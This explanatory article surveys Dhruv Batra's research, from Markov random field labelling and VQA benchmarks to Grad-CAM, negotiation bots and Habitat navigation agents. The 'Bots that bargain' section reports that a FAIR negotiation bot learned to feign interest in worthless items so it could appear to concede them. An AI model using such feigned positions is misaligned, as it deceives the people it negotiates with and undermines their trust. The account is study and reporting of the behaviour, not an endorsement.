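# Dhruv Batra: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Georgia Tech, Meta FAIR and Yutori

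## Who is Dhruv Batra, and how did his career begin?

Dhruv Batra is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief scientist of Yutori, a company that builds AI agents for the web. He trained in computer vision, which enables computers to extract information from images and video, and then taught at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech. He also worked at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (formerly Facebook AI Research), from 2016 until he left to start Yutori in 2024.

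His best-known work is on visual question answering (VQA), which means answering free-form questions about an image. He and his co-authors turned it into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. According to AI Engineer's conference speaker page, *Dhruv Batra*, he also co-developed Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's prediction, and worked on Habitat, a 3D simulator. In 2019 he received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), a US government honour.

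Batra's work often involves agents, which are AI systems that observe an environment, choose actions and see their results. Embodied AI is research on agents that perceive and act in a physical space or a simulation of one. These agents often learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. Practice is easier to run in a simulator than on a real robot, but the robot has to work in an actual kitchen, so researchers care about sim-to-real transfer, or how well a skill learned in simulation works on a real robot. At Yutori, the environment is a screen. A computer-use model operates software through its screen by clicking, typing and scrolling.

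### Posts and dates

The table follows Batra's 2024 CV, except for the Yutori row and the end dates of his associate professor and senior director posts, which the CV lists as current.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | B.Tech. | Institute of Technology, Banaras Hindu University (now IIT-BHU) |
| 2006 | M.S. | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2010 | Ph.D. | Carnegie Mellon University |
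| Sep 2010 – Dec 2012 | Research assistant professor | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTI-Chicago) |
| Jan 2013 – Aug 2016 | Assistant professor | Virginia Tech |
| Fall 2016 – spring 2019 | Assistant professor | Georgia Tech |
| Fall 2019 – Jul 2024 | Associate professor | Georgia Tech |
| Fall 2016 – summer 2017 | Visiting researcher | FAIR |
| Aug 2017 – Aug 2021 | Research scientist | FAIR |
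| Aug 2021 – Jan 2024 | Research director | FAIR |
| "Aug 2021" – 2024 | Senior director | FAIR |
| 2024 – | Co-founder and chief scientist | Yutori |

Some of these dates are unreliable. Batra's CV gives August 2021 as the start date for both director titles, although one is a step above the other. Most likely, he was promoted in January 2024, when the lower title ends, and copied the old start date into the new entry. TWIML AI's *Dhruv Batra*, a biography from his Meta years, lists only the lower title.

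An outdated Georgia Tech page still lists him as an associate professor. The July 2024 end date is less trustworthy than the rest of the table because it comes from Stackforce's *Dhruv Batra*, an aggregator's career profile that also says he started at Yutori in May 2024. The sources also differ slightly on his master's degree, which the CV dates to 2006 and both Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech date to 2007.

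### The thesis: a label for every pixel

Batra finished his doctorate in August 2010 under Tsuhan Chen, who also chaired his committee. His thesis was titled *On Graph-Structured Discrete Labelling Problems in Computer Vision*.

Take a photograph of someone at dinner. The computer has to give every pixel one label from a short list, say person, table or plate. The colour and texture around a pixel offer some evidence about its label, but the evidence is noisy, and a program that decided each pixel alone would produce a speckled mess. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, though. So the researcher writes down two kinds of cost. Each pixel has a cost for each label it might take, low where the evidence fits. Each pair of neighbours has a further cost, which is higher when their labels disagree. The total is the energy of the labelling *y*:

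E(y) = Σ θᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ θᵢⱼ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The first sum runs over pixels and the second over pairs of neighbouring pixels. The pixels and the links between neighbours form a graph, hence "graph-structured". A probability model built this way is a Markov random field, in which a labelling with lower energy has higher probability. Finding the most probable labelling is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference.

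Many computer vision tasks have the same form and differ only in their labels and costs. *Beyond Trees* (Batra, Gallagher and colleagues, 2010), a conference poster from the end of Batra's doctorate, shows about eight of them, including removing noise from a picture, estimating depth from two cameras, and matching faces in a snapshot to names in its caption.

The difficulty is finding the best labelling, since two million pixels with two possible labels each give 2 to the power of 2,000,000 labellings. With two labels, graph-cut algorithms can still find the exact best one in seconds if the pairwise costs favour agreement in the right way. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody has a fast method that works on every case.

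*Beyond Trees* was one of Batra's attempts to solve the hard cases. Exact answers are easy to compute on a tree, a graph without loops, so a common approach broke a difficult graph into trees and combined the results. Batra and his co-authors used larger pieces called outer-planar graphs, which can be drawn flat with no lines crossing and every node on the outside edge. These can contain loops but still allow exact answers. They also suit images, because a grid of pixels is planar and two outer-planar graphs can cover any planar graph.

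He also worked on co-segmentation, a more practical version of labelling in which a program cuts the same object out of a group of related photographs, guided by a user's scribbles. His CV lists several papers on this from 2009 onwards and a short book in 2011, written with Chen, Devi Parikh and others. Parikh later became his co-author on VQA and his co-founder at Yutori.

### Diverse M-Best

All of this work aimed to find the lowest-energy labelling, but by the time Batra reached TTI-Chicago there was good reason to doubt that this was the right goal. Studies of several vision problems had repeatedly found that models assigned the correct, hand-drawn labelling a lower probability than the lowest-energy one. A better search could not fix these errors, because they came from the model.

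One response was to build richer models, which are harder to search. In their 2012 paper *Diverse M-Best Solutions in Markov Random Fields*, Batra, Yadollahpour and colleagues instead kept the simple model and used it to produce several answers.

Existing algorithms for doing that, known as M-best MAP, find the best labelling, then the second best, then the third. They are close to useless on images because the second-best labelling of a two-megapixel photograph is nearly always the best one with a few pixels changed, and even the top ten or fifty labellings are almost identical.

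So Batra and colleagues made difference part of the objective. Call the best labelling y1. To get the second guess, find the *y* that minimises

E(y) − λ · (number of pixels that differ from y1)

where λ is the size of the reward for each changed pixel. For a third guess, subtract a reward for differing from each of the first two, and so on.

A toy example shows what the extra term does. Three pixels lie in a line, and each is labelled foreground (F) or background (B). Each F has a penalty of 0, each B has a penalty of 0.6, and each pair of neighbours with different labels adds 1. Mirror images such as FFB and BFF have the same total penalty, so six rows cover all eight labellings.

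| Labelling | Energy | Pixels that differ from FFF | Score with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FFB | 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| BBB | 1.8 | 3 | −0.3 |
| FBB | 2.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| FBF | 2.6 | 1 | 1.9 |
| BFB | 3.2 | 2 | 1.8 |

FFF is best, at 0. The plain runner-up is FFB, at 1.6, which is almost the same picture. With λ = 0.7, the second guess is instead BBB, at −0.3, which offers a real alternative because it means there may be no object in the picture.

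The new problem is no harder than the old one, which was probably its main attraction for practitioners. Rewarding a pixel for leaving its old label is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ for keeping that label. In the toy case, one raises the penalty for F from 0 to 0.7 and runs the same solver again. BBB now has a total penalty of 1.8 and FFF has 2.1, the same gap of 0.3 as before. The penalties between neighbours don't change, so if graph cuts could solve the first problem exactly, they can also solve the second exactly.

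In the toy case, the solver returns FFF again if λ is below 0.6. If λ is too large, the search can skip plausible alternatives and return strange ones. Batra and his colleagues tuned λ on images set aside for the purpose.

The paper starts from a strict version of the problem, which is to find the lowest-energy labelling that differs from y1 in at least *k* pixels. The λ version only approximates this, so it can miss labellings that the strict version would find. In the toy case with *k* = 1, the strict answer is FFB, which no value of λ produces. This does no harm here, because FFB was an unwanted answer.

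Batra and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a user scribbles on an object and the program cuts it out. They marked up 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard set of labelled images, using 50 to tune the system and 50 to test it. The single best labelling got 91.54% of pixels right. They then produced five more guesses for each image and scored the best of the six, a reasonable measure because a user could look at six cutouts and click on one. Ordinary M-best raised the score only to 91.59%. Flipping pixels at random gave 91.68%, and flipping those with the least certain labels gave 93.17%. Diverse M-Best reached 95.16%, removing a little over two fifths of the errors in the single best labelling.

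The second task was to assign every pixel to one of 20 kinds of object or to the background. The score was intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. On the validation images, the first guess scored 24.8% on average, and the best of ten diverse guesses scored 42.3%. On the separate test images, the score rose from 28.3% to 41.1%. Changing the least certain pixels scored only 25.1% on the validation images. Ordinary M-best was impractical on this model because each additional guess for each image would have taken an estimated ten years of processor time.

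These gains are upper limits on what a working system could achieve, because the researchers picked the best guess for each validation image by checking it against the correct answer, and for each test image by eye, neither of which a program could do. The comparison with rival systems is also imprecise. With 30 guesses, the validation score reached about 48%, and the paper gives the lead over the state of the art as nearly 7 points in one passage and 10 in another. The winner of the 2010 competition scored 40.1%, which would make the lead about 8 points, but that score was on the test images, and the researchers warn that the two sets are not directly comparable. On the test images, their hand-picked result was one point ahead of that winner.

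The third experiment is better evidence because a program chose among the guesses. It tested tracking a person's limbs through four video clips. Diverse M-Best proposed many poses for each frame, and a second model chose one per frame to keep the movement smooth. Diverse M-Best gave the best tracks in the vast majority of settings. On two of the clips, it beat an earlier multiple-guess method by 10 and 4 percentage points.

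A year later, Yadollahpour, Batra and Shakhnarovich (2013), in *Discriminative Re-ranking of Diverse Segmentations*, trained a second model to choose among whole segmentations without seeing the correct answer. This model only has to compare a short list of finished candidates, so it can use features of the whole image that would make the original search intractable. The system scored 48.1%, a state-of-the-art result at the time.

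Other researchers adopted the method and also found a weakness in it. A Heidelberg University research group's project page, *Diverse Solutions to Graphical Models*, lists it as the baseline in a line of work that has had many practical uses since 2012. The group objects that Batra's procedure fixes each guess before finding the next and never revises it, so the guesses may not be the best *set*. The group instead computes all the guesses jointly.

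### Several guesses as a research programme

At Virginia Tech, Batra developed the method into a general view of how machine perception should work. In a talk abstract posted by the CMU Robotics Institute, he says that a child who is unsure of an answer makes guesses, and he contrasts this with perception programs that face a great deal of ambiguity.

Batra received three federal grants in the spring of 2014. The largest was a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, which provided $500,000 over five years for a project titled "Holistic Scene Understanding with Multiple Hypotheses from Vision Modules". The Army Research Office gave him a young investigator award of $150,000 over three years, and the Navy gave him a grant of $360,000.

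"Computers do not do so well with ambiguity," Batra said in 2014. Virginia Tech's *Dhruv Batra seeks to remove ambiguity in computer visual recognition systems* (2014) gives an example of the problem he meant to solve, in which a face detector reports a face in a patch of branches and shadow. The patch does look like a face on its own, but a face floating in a treetop conflicts with the results of the vision system's other modules, which estimate the 3D layout of the scene, the positions of objects and the poses of people. A later step can resolve the conflict by picking the combination of answers that makes sense as a whole, but only if each module passes on several plausible answers instead of one.

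His group also tried this on problems that combine vision and language. In the caption "a man beside a dog on a sofa", grammar alone does not settle who is on the sofa. The picture might settle it if the parser and the image labeller each keep more than one possible reading.

In 2018 the Army Research Office chose Batra from among its earlier young investigators for another, larger award of $1 million over five years. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, the aim by then was to make AI systems more transparent, explainable and trustworthy.

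Meanwhile, deep neural networks were replacing the hand-built energy models of his thesis, and Batra's group applied the idea to them. *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2016), with Batra as senior author, made it part of training. Several networks train together, and each example mostly updates the network that already handles it best, so the networks come to specialise in different kinds of examples. Diverse Beam Search, from the same group and year, extended the approach of Diverse M-Best from pixels to sentences by penalising a candidate sentence for using words that earlier candidates had already used.

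## What did his university group show about machines that see, answer and explain?

From 2015, Batra did much of his university research with his wife, Devi Parikh. She ran her own group alongside his at Virginia Tech and then Georgia Tech, and they shared grants and co-wrote dozens of papers. Abhishek Das, the third founder of Yutori, joined Batra's group as an intern in autumn 2015 and stayed for a doctorate, which he finished in March 2020 before joining Facebook AI Research. He was first author of *Visual Dialog* (2017), on conversations about an image, and *Embodied Question Answering* (2018).

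Batra's CV also lists where other members of the group went. Aishwarya Agrawal, one of three lead authors of the VQA paper, left for Google DeepMind in 2019. Yash Goyal, who helped repair the VQA dataset, went to Samsung's AI lab, and Michael Cogswell, who worked on Grad-CAM, went to the research institute SRI. Stefan Lee, a postdoc and then a research scientist, became an assistant professor at Oregon State University.

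In much of its work, Batra's group found that a system can score well without doing what its designers intended.

### Visual question answering

Around 2015, many vision researchers were working on programs that write image captions. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) argued in *VQA* that captions were too easy a test, because a program could write a passable one from a rough idea of the scene and statistics about which words go together. Answering a question such as "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" requires a specific detail, and the answer is short enough for a program to grade.

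They started with 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and added 50,000 clip-art scenes for studying reasoning without the difficulties of real photographs. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote three questions for each picture. They were told to ask questions that any person could answer by looking at the picture, but that would stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object in it. Ten other workers answered each of the roughly 760,000 questions with the picture in view, and three more answered without it, for a total of about 10 million answers.

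People often disagree about the right answer, so the scoring rule gives partial credit:

score = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

Suppose ten people say what colour a wall is, and six write "white", two "tan" and two "off-white". A program that answers "white" scores 1, and one that answers "tan" scores 2/3. (The researchers then average the score over every set of nine of the ten people, to make it comparable with human scores, which brings "tan" down to 0.6.)

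Their best model turned the picture and the question into two lists of numbers, multiplied the lists entry by entry, and used the result to choose among the 1,000 most common answers. In the revised version of the paper, the model scored 58.16% and people scored 83.30%. People scored below 100% partly because answers must match exactly, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different.

The researchers also estimated that the model did as well as a child aged 4.74 years. This estimate is weak because it is based on crowd workers' guesses about how old someone would have to be to answer each question.

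More worryingly, a version of the model that never saw the picture scored 50.39%, and adding the picture raised that only to 57.75% on the same test questions. People who answered without the picture scored 40.81%. The model did better than they did because it had learned patterns in the dataset.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) described some of these habits. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". On questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would score 87%. The workers had written their questions while looking at the picture, so they rarely asked about things that weren't in it, such as a clock tower.

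### The balanced dataset

To fix this, Goyal and colleagues gave each question a second picture with a different answer. A worker saw a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, then picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new picture had to show a woman doing something else. Ten more people then answered the question for the new picture. A program that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it cannot get both right.

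The new dataset had about 1.1 million question-picture pairs, nearly twice as many as the old one, but it was not perfectly balanced. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second picture among the 24. A question about the color of a banana, for example, is hard to match because most bananas are yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer for the second picture was the same as for the first.

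The table gives the accuracy of three models, in per cent.

| Model | Old training data, old test | Old training data, balanced test | Balanced training data of similar size, balanced test | All balanced training data, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| The 2015 VQA model | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

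The challenge winner scored about six points lower on the balanced questions, and its score on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Retraining it on balanced data recovered most of the loss, but only about two points came from the balancing itself, and the other three came from having twice as much data. Still, the winner's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16, which suggests that the picture now mattered more.

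Goyal and colleagues trained another model from Batra and Parikh's groups on the old data. It gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in only 17.7%.

Batra, Parikh and their students ran the first VQA challenge at a vision conference in 2016. The balanced dataset became version 2.0 of the benchmark. In 2025, according to AI Engineer, the challenge series received the Mark Everingham Prize for service to the computer vision community.

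### Grad-CAM

The balanced dataset can reveal that a model often ignores pictures, but not which part of a particular picture led to a particular answer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed showing this with a heat map that anyone could compute for an existing network.

The method applies to convolutional neural networks, then the standard type for images. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid, perhaps 14 by 14, that records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. Call the *k*-th map *Aₖ*, and let *y* be the network's score for the class in question, say "cat". Grad-CAM first works out the gradient of *y* with respect to every cell of every map, which is how much the cat score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the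 *Z* cells of a map to get a single weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with 4 on the ear map and 1 on the wheel map gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the heat map marks it. A cell with 0 and 5 gets −1.5, which becomes 0. Without this last step of replacing negative values with 0, the heat map would sometimes also mark regions that belong to other classes.

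An earlier method, CAM, needed a network with a particular design, which meant retraining and some loss of accuracy. Grad-CAM works without redesigning or retraining the network, and it also works for captions and VQA. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The heat map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the one for "yellow" covered the cap.

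Their most practical example was a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on pictures from the image search that had supplied its training data, but scored only 82% on a more balanced test. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network, which then scored 90%.

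### Do the heat maps explain anything?

A 14-by-14 heat map is blurry, so Selvaraju and colleagues also made a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM. They multiplied the heat map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that picks out fine detail such as whiskers and stripes. They used Guided Grad-CAM in their two main studies with people.

In one test of Guided Grad-CAM, 43 crowd workers looked at explanations for pictures that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each explanation was about. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM's improvement over chance was modest.

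In the other, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, one known to be more accurate, on pictures both had classified correctly. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. The more accurate network scored an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could pick out the better network from either kind of explanation, but Guided Grad-CAM helped a little more.

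Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, tested whether such pictures depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the explanations. This destroys what the network has learned, so a real explanation should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship between images and labels, and compared the explanations with those from properly trained networks.

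Plain Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Grad-CAM failed because its pictures hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Backpropagation failed in the same way, and its output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People find outlines of a bird convincing as an explanation for "bird", even when the network used to produce them can't recognize birds.

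This casts more doubt on the two human studies than on Grad-CAM itself, because the version that impressed the crowd workers is the one that failed. It doesn't affect the doctor and nurse example or the tests in which plain Grad-CAM located objects. In one of those tests, the brightest point of the heat map had to fall on the named object, and the method also got credit for rejecting objects that weren't there. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a rival method 60.30%.

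Grad-CAM passed the check, but on one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare pictures, its maps stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet, so it is a low bar. Even so, most of the methods tested fell short, and only two passed fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

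A sensible-looking heat map also doesn't mean that the network's answer is right. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM still located the cat and the dog. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but a user who looked only at the "cat" map couldn't tell that the network had given "cat" almost no probability.

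### Awards for work on transparent systems

US defence agencies paid for much of this research. Batra's 2014 Army grant had "transparent" in its title, two years before Grad-CAM. In 2017 (2016 according to Georgia Tech), the Office of Naval Research gave him its Young Investigator award, a grant for early-career academics, for a project called "Explainable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems". From 2017 to 2021 he was also the lead academic on a project about explainable question answering, which the defence company Raytheon ran for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

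The Army's larger award of 2018 supported "Towards Transparent Machine Perception Systems". The Army modelled that award on PECASE, the US government's highest honour for early-career scientists and engineers. Federal agencies nominate candidates for PECASE and the president makes the award. According to AI Engineer, Batra received a PECASE for research on explainable AI and the interpretability of neural networks.

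### Bots that bargain

By 2017, Batra and Parikh were also working at FAIR, where they joined a project on negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players exchanged messages to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole pile. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then improved it with reinforcement learning and planning. For reinforcement learning, the bot practised against a copy of the imitation model and received its points as the reward. To plan, it generated ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

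With both improvements, the bot averaged 4.6 points against people, who averaged 4.2. The imitation bot had averaged 4.7 to people's 5.8, so the improved bot outscored its partners without scoring more than the earlier bot. Its deals were worth an average of 8.0 points, up from 6.2. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of conversations, down from 76.5%, because people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

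The bot also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it. In one conversation, it had two hats worth 5 points each, while the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for both hats and all the books. When its partner refused, it conceded the books and took the hats, for the maximum 10 points. Lewis and colleagues call this learning to deceive and report numerous cases but give no count. Nobody had programmed the tactic. It is unclear whether the bot had any notion of what its partner believed, because training would have favored such messages simply for leading to higher scores.

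Only one of the two bots learned during practice. When both learned, their messages drifted away from English. Gizmodo Australia quotes Batra explaining that a bot might say "the" five times to mean it wanted five copies of an item, much as groups of people invent shorthand.

That summer, newspapers reported the drift as Facebook shutting down bots that had invented their own language, and many implied that the researchers were frightened. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers had only adjusted the experiment, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people and a private language was no use for that.

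Batra replied to the coverage on Facebook on 31 July 2017, according to The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* Netimperative quotes him calling some of it "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that changing an experiment's parameters is not "shutting down AI", and that if it were, every AI researcher would be doing so whenever they stopped a job on a computer. The headlines had some basis, since Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English. Lewis also said that there had been no panic and that the project continued.

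### Invented languages

Batra's post also pointed out that researchers had studied invented languages for decades. He had just co-written a paper on the subject. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) questioned recent reports that bots left to cooperate would develop something like human language. It won one of four best paper awards at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

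In their game, one bot sees an object, such as a red, filled square. The other bot has to find out two of the object's properties, say shape and colour, by asking two questions. The bots' words are symbols with no meaning at the start, and both bots get a reward if the final guess is right. There are 64 objects, and the researchers kept about a fifth of them for testing.

| Symbols for the asker / answerer | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
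|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 / 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own code. This worked perfectly for objects that had a code, but new objects had none. Smaller vocabularies gave the questioner 3 symbols, enough for one per property, and the answerer 12, enough for one per possible value. The bots instead developed a code in which the meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first.

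Each symbol got a stable meaning only when the researchers also took away the answerer's memory and left it four symbols. The asker used Y for "what shape?" and X for "what colour?". For the red square, the answerer replied 2 for square and 4 for red. Such a language is compositional, meaning that its users can combine known parts to describe something new. This is why the bots now did much better on unfamiliar objects. They still got about a quarter of those cases wrong, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong answer to the right question.

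## What did he lead at Meta, and what does he think embodiment is for?

By December 2023, Batra was leading FAIR's embodied AI and robotics efforts, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote Dhruv Batra and Arjun Majumdar* (2023). A visual question answering (VQA) program can't look elsewhere if the photograph it is given doesn't show the answer. At FAIR, Batra worked on agents that can go and look for it.

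### Walking to the answer

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) placed an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asked it a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent had a forward-facing camera and no floor plan. It could move forward, turn left or right, and stop. A good agent would head for the garage, because that is where people keep cars.

The researchers used templates to generate 5,281 questions about 767 houses, and tested the agents in houses not used for training. They also threw out questions with predictable answers. For example, an agent that has learned that refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens has no reason to look for one.

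The agent first learned to copy the shortest path to the object, starting ten steps away and then gradually further back. It then trained with reinforcement learning, earning 5 points for a correct answer and a small reward for each move towards the object.

The early agents navigated poorly, and the simpler designs finished farther from the object than they had started. The best navigator had completed only the first stage of training. When it started 50 steps away, it finished 12 centimetres closer to the object on average, while people steering the same virtual robot finished 2.85 metres closer. Reinforcement learning made the agent enter the right room more often, but it tended to walk past the object.

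The agents' movements hardly affected their answers. Each agent ranked 172 possible answers, and the score was the average rank of the correct one. From 50 steps away, the agent with both stages of training scored 3.22. An agent that moved around without knowing the question scored 3.31, and the same answering program scored 3.21 when the researchers led it along the shortest path. Das and colleagues point out that the shortest path may not end with a good view. Even so, the small differences suggest that the agents still relied heavily on guesswork, as the early VQA models had.

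### Habitat

Agents like these need a lot of practice, and the simulators of the time were slow. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), with Batra as senior author, introduced a faster one. The simulator loads a 3D scan of a real building, puts a virtual robot inside, and computes what the robot's sensors would detect after each move. Researchers can change the building, the robot or the task separately, which makes results easier to compare.

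Earlier simulators of realistic interiors produced tens or hundreds of images a second. Habitat could produce more than 10,000 small images a second on one graphics processor (GPU). Generating 75 million images takes about two hours at 10,000 a second, compared with almost nine days at 100 a second.

This speed let the researchers revisit a comparison between two ways of navigating. A map-based robot uses simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) to build a map while tracking its own position, and then plans a route. A learned agent has no explicit map and learns to navigate through reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had trained learned agents for about 5 million steps and concluded that map-based navigation was better. Savva and colleagues trained theirs for 75 million steps.

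The task, known as PointGoal navigation, was to reach a set of coordinates in an unfamiliar building and stop within 20 centimetres of them. The score rewards short routes:

score = S × l ÷ max(p, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route taken. An agent that walks 12.5 metres when 10 would do scores 0.8. The table gives results on two collections of scanned buildings, Gibson and Matterport3D.

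| Agent | Gibson: success | Gibson: score | Matterport3D: success | Matterport3D: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, depth camera | 89% | 0.79 | 69% | 0.54 |
| Learned, colour and depth cameras | 80% | 0.70 | 53% | 0.42 |
| Map-based, colour and depth cameras | 62% | 0.51 | 47% | 0.39 |
| Learned, colour camera | 64% | 0.46 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Learned, no camera | 62% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.25 |

The learned agent with a depth camera overtook the map-based robot after roughly 10 million steps in Gibson and 30 million in Matterport3D, so the earlier studies had stopped too soon. But when the learned agent had the same two cameras as the map-based robot, it was only 0.03 ahead in Matterport3D. The map-based robot was also a single existing system with its original settings, and Savva and colleagues did not claim that learning is inherently better.

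*Habitat 2.0* (2021) let robots in the simulated homes move objects and open drawers and cabinets, for chores such as tidying a house or setting a table. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) added simulated people, whom a real person can control, so that researchers could study robots that follow people or share chores with them.

### DD-PPO: 80 years of practice in under three days

The learned agents were still improving at 75 million steps. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) spread the training over many GPUs to find out when the agents would stop improving. They built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update.

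Many earlier systems had a central computer that held the network while thousands of ordinary processors gathered experience for it. That suits simple video games. A 3D simulator needs GPUs, which are scarcer, and the large networks that process images would overload the central computer. DD-PPO has no central computer, and every GPU does the same job:

1. Each GPU holds an identical copy of the network and runs four virtual robots in different buildings.
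2. It collects up to 128 steps of experience, then calculates its gradient, meaning how each number in the network should change to earn more reward.
3. The GPUs share their gradients and take the average.
4. Each GPU applies that average to its own copy, so the copies stay identical, and the cycle begins again.

With N GPUs, network θ and gradients g₁ to g_N, the update is

θ_new = update(θ, (g₁ + … + g_N) ÷ N)

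Large buildings take longer to simulate, and one slow GPU could hold up all the others. So once a set share of the GPUs have finished collecting experience (60% worked well), the rest stop early and use what they have. With 128 GPUs, training ran 107 times as fast as with one.

Wijmans and colleagues used 64 GPUs to train an agent for 2.5 billion steps in 2.75 days. At one step a second, a person would need about 80 years. In buildings it had never seen, one version of the agent reached the goal in 99.9% of validation runs and 98.8% of test runs. The version that took the most direct routes scored 0.948 on the test, where a perfect score of 1 requires knowing the shortest route in advance. The agent reached 90% of its peak performance after 100 million steps.

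The researchers called the task essentially solved for an agent with a perfect GPS and compass, which no real robot has indoors. With only a colour camera, the agent scored 0.15 after the same 2.5 billion steps.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

The DD-PPO agent navigated well without being given a map. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) investigated how in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, using an agent with no camera or sense of touch. It knew only the coordinates of the goal and how far it had moved and turned. Its network was a standard type that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory, with no component designed to hold a map.

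This blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of runs in new buildings, about the same as an earlier agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Its routes were less direct, scoring 62.9% against 83.0%. It mostly followed walls, but did better than a simple wall-following program that always knew whether to turn left or right (46%).

When the researchers erased all of the agent's memory except the latest step, its success rate fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving until the agent could draw on about 1,000 steps. The memory also recorded collisions, although the agent had no collision sensor. A simple classifier given only the memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused one.

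To test whether the memory held anything like a map, the researchers let an agent walk from A to B and copied its final memory into a second blind agent standing at A. The second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, took shortcuts and scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did equally well going from B to A, so it wasn't replaying a list of moves. Some of that improvement didn't come from the memory, because agents that started with an empty one also beat the first agent. The fairer comparison is with those agents, which the second agent beat by 13 points. A memory from an untrained network that had followed the same route was no better than an empty one.

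The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, limited to the area within 2.5 metres of its route. The plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average (intersection over union), compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The plans were rough, and some of what they showed came from what the drawing network had learned about buildings in general. For instance, when the agent had walked beside one wall, the plan often showed a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

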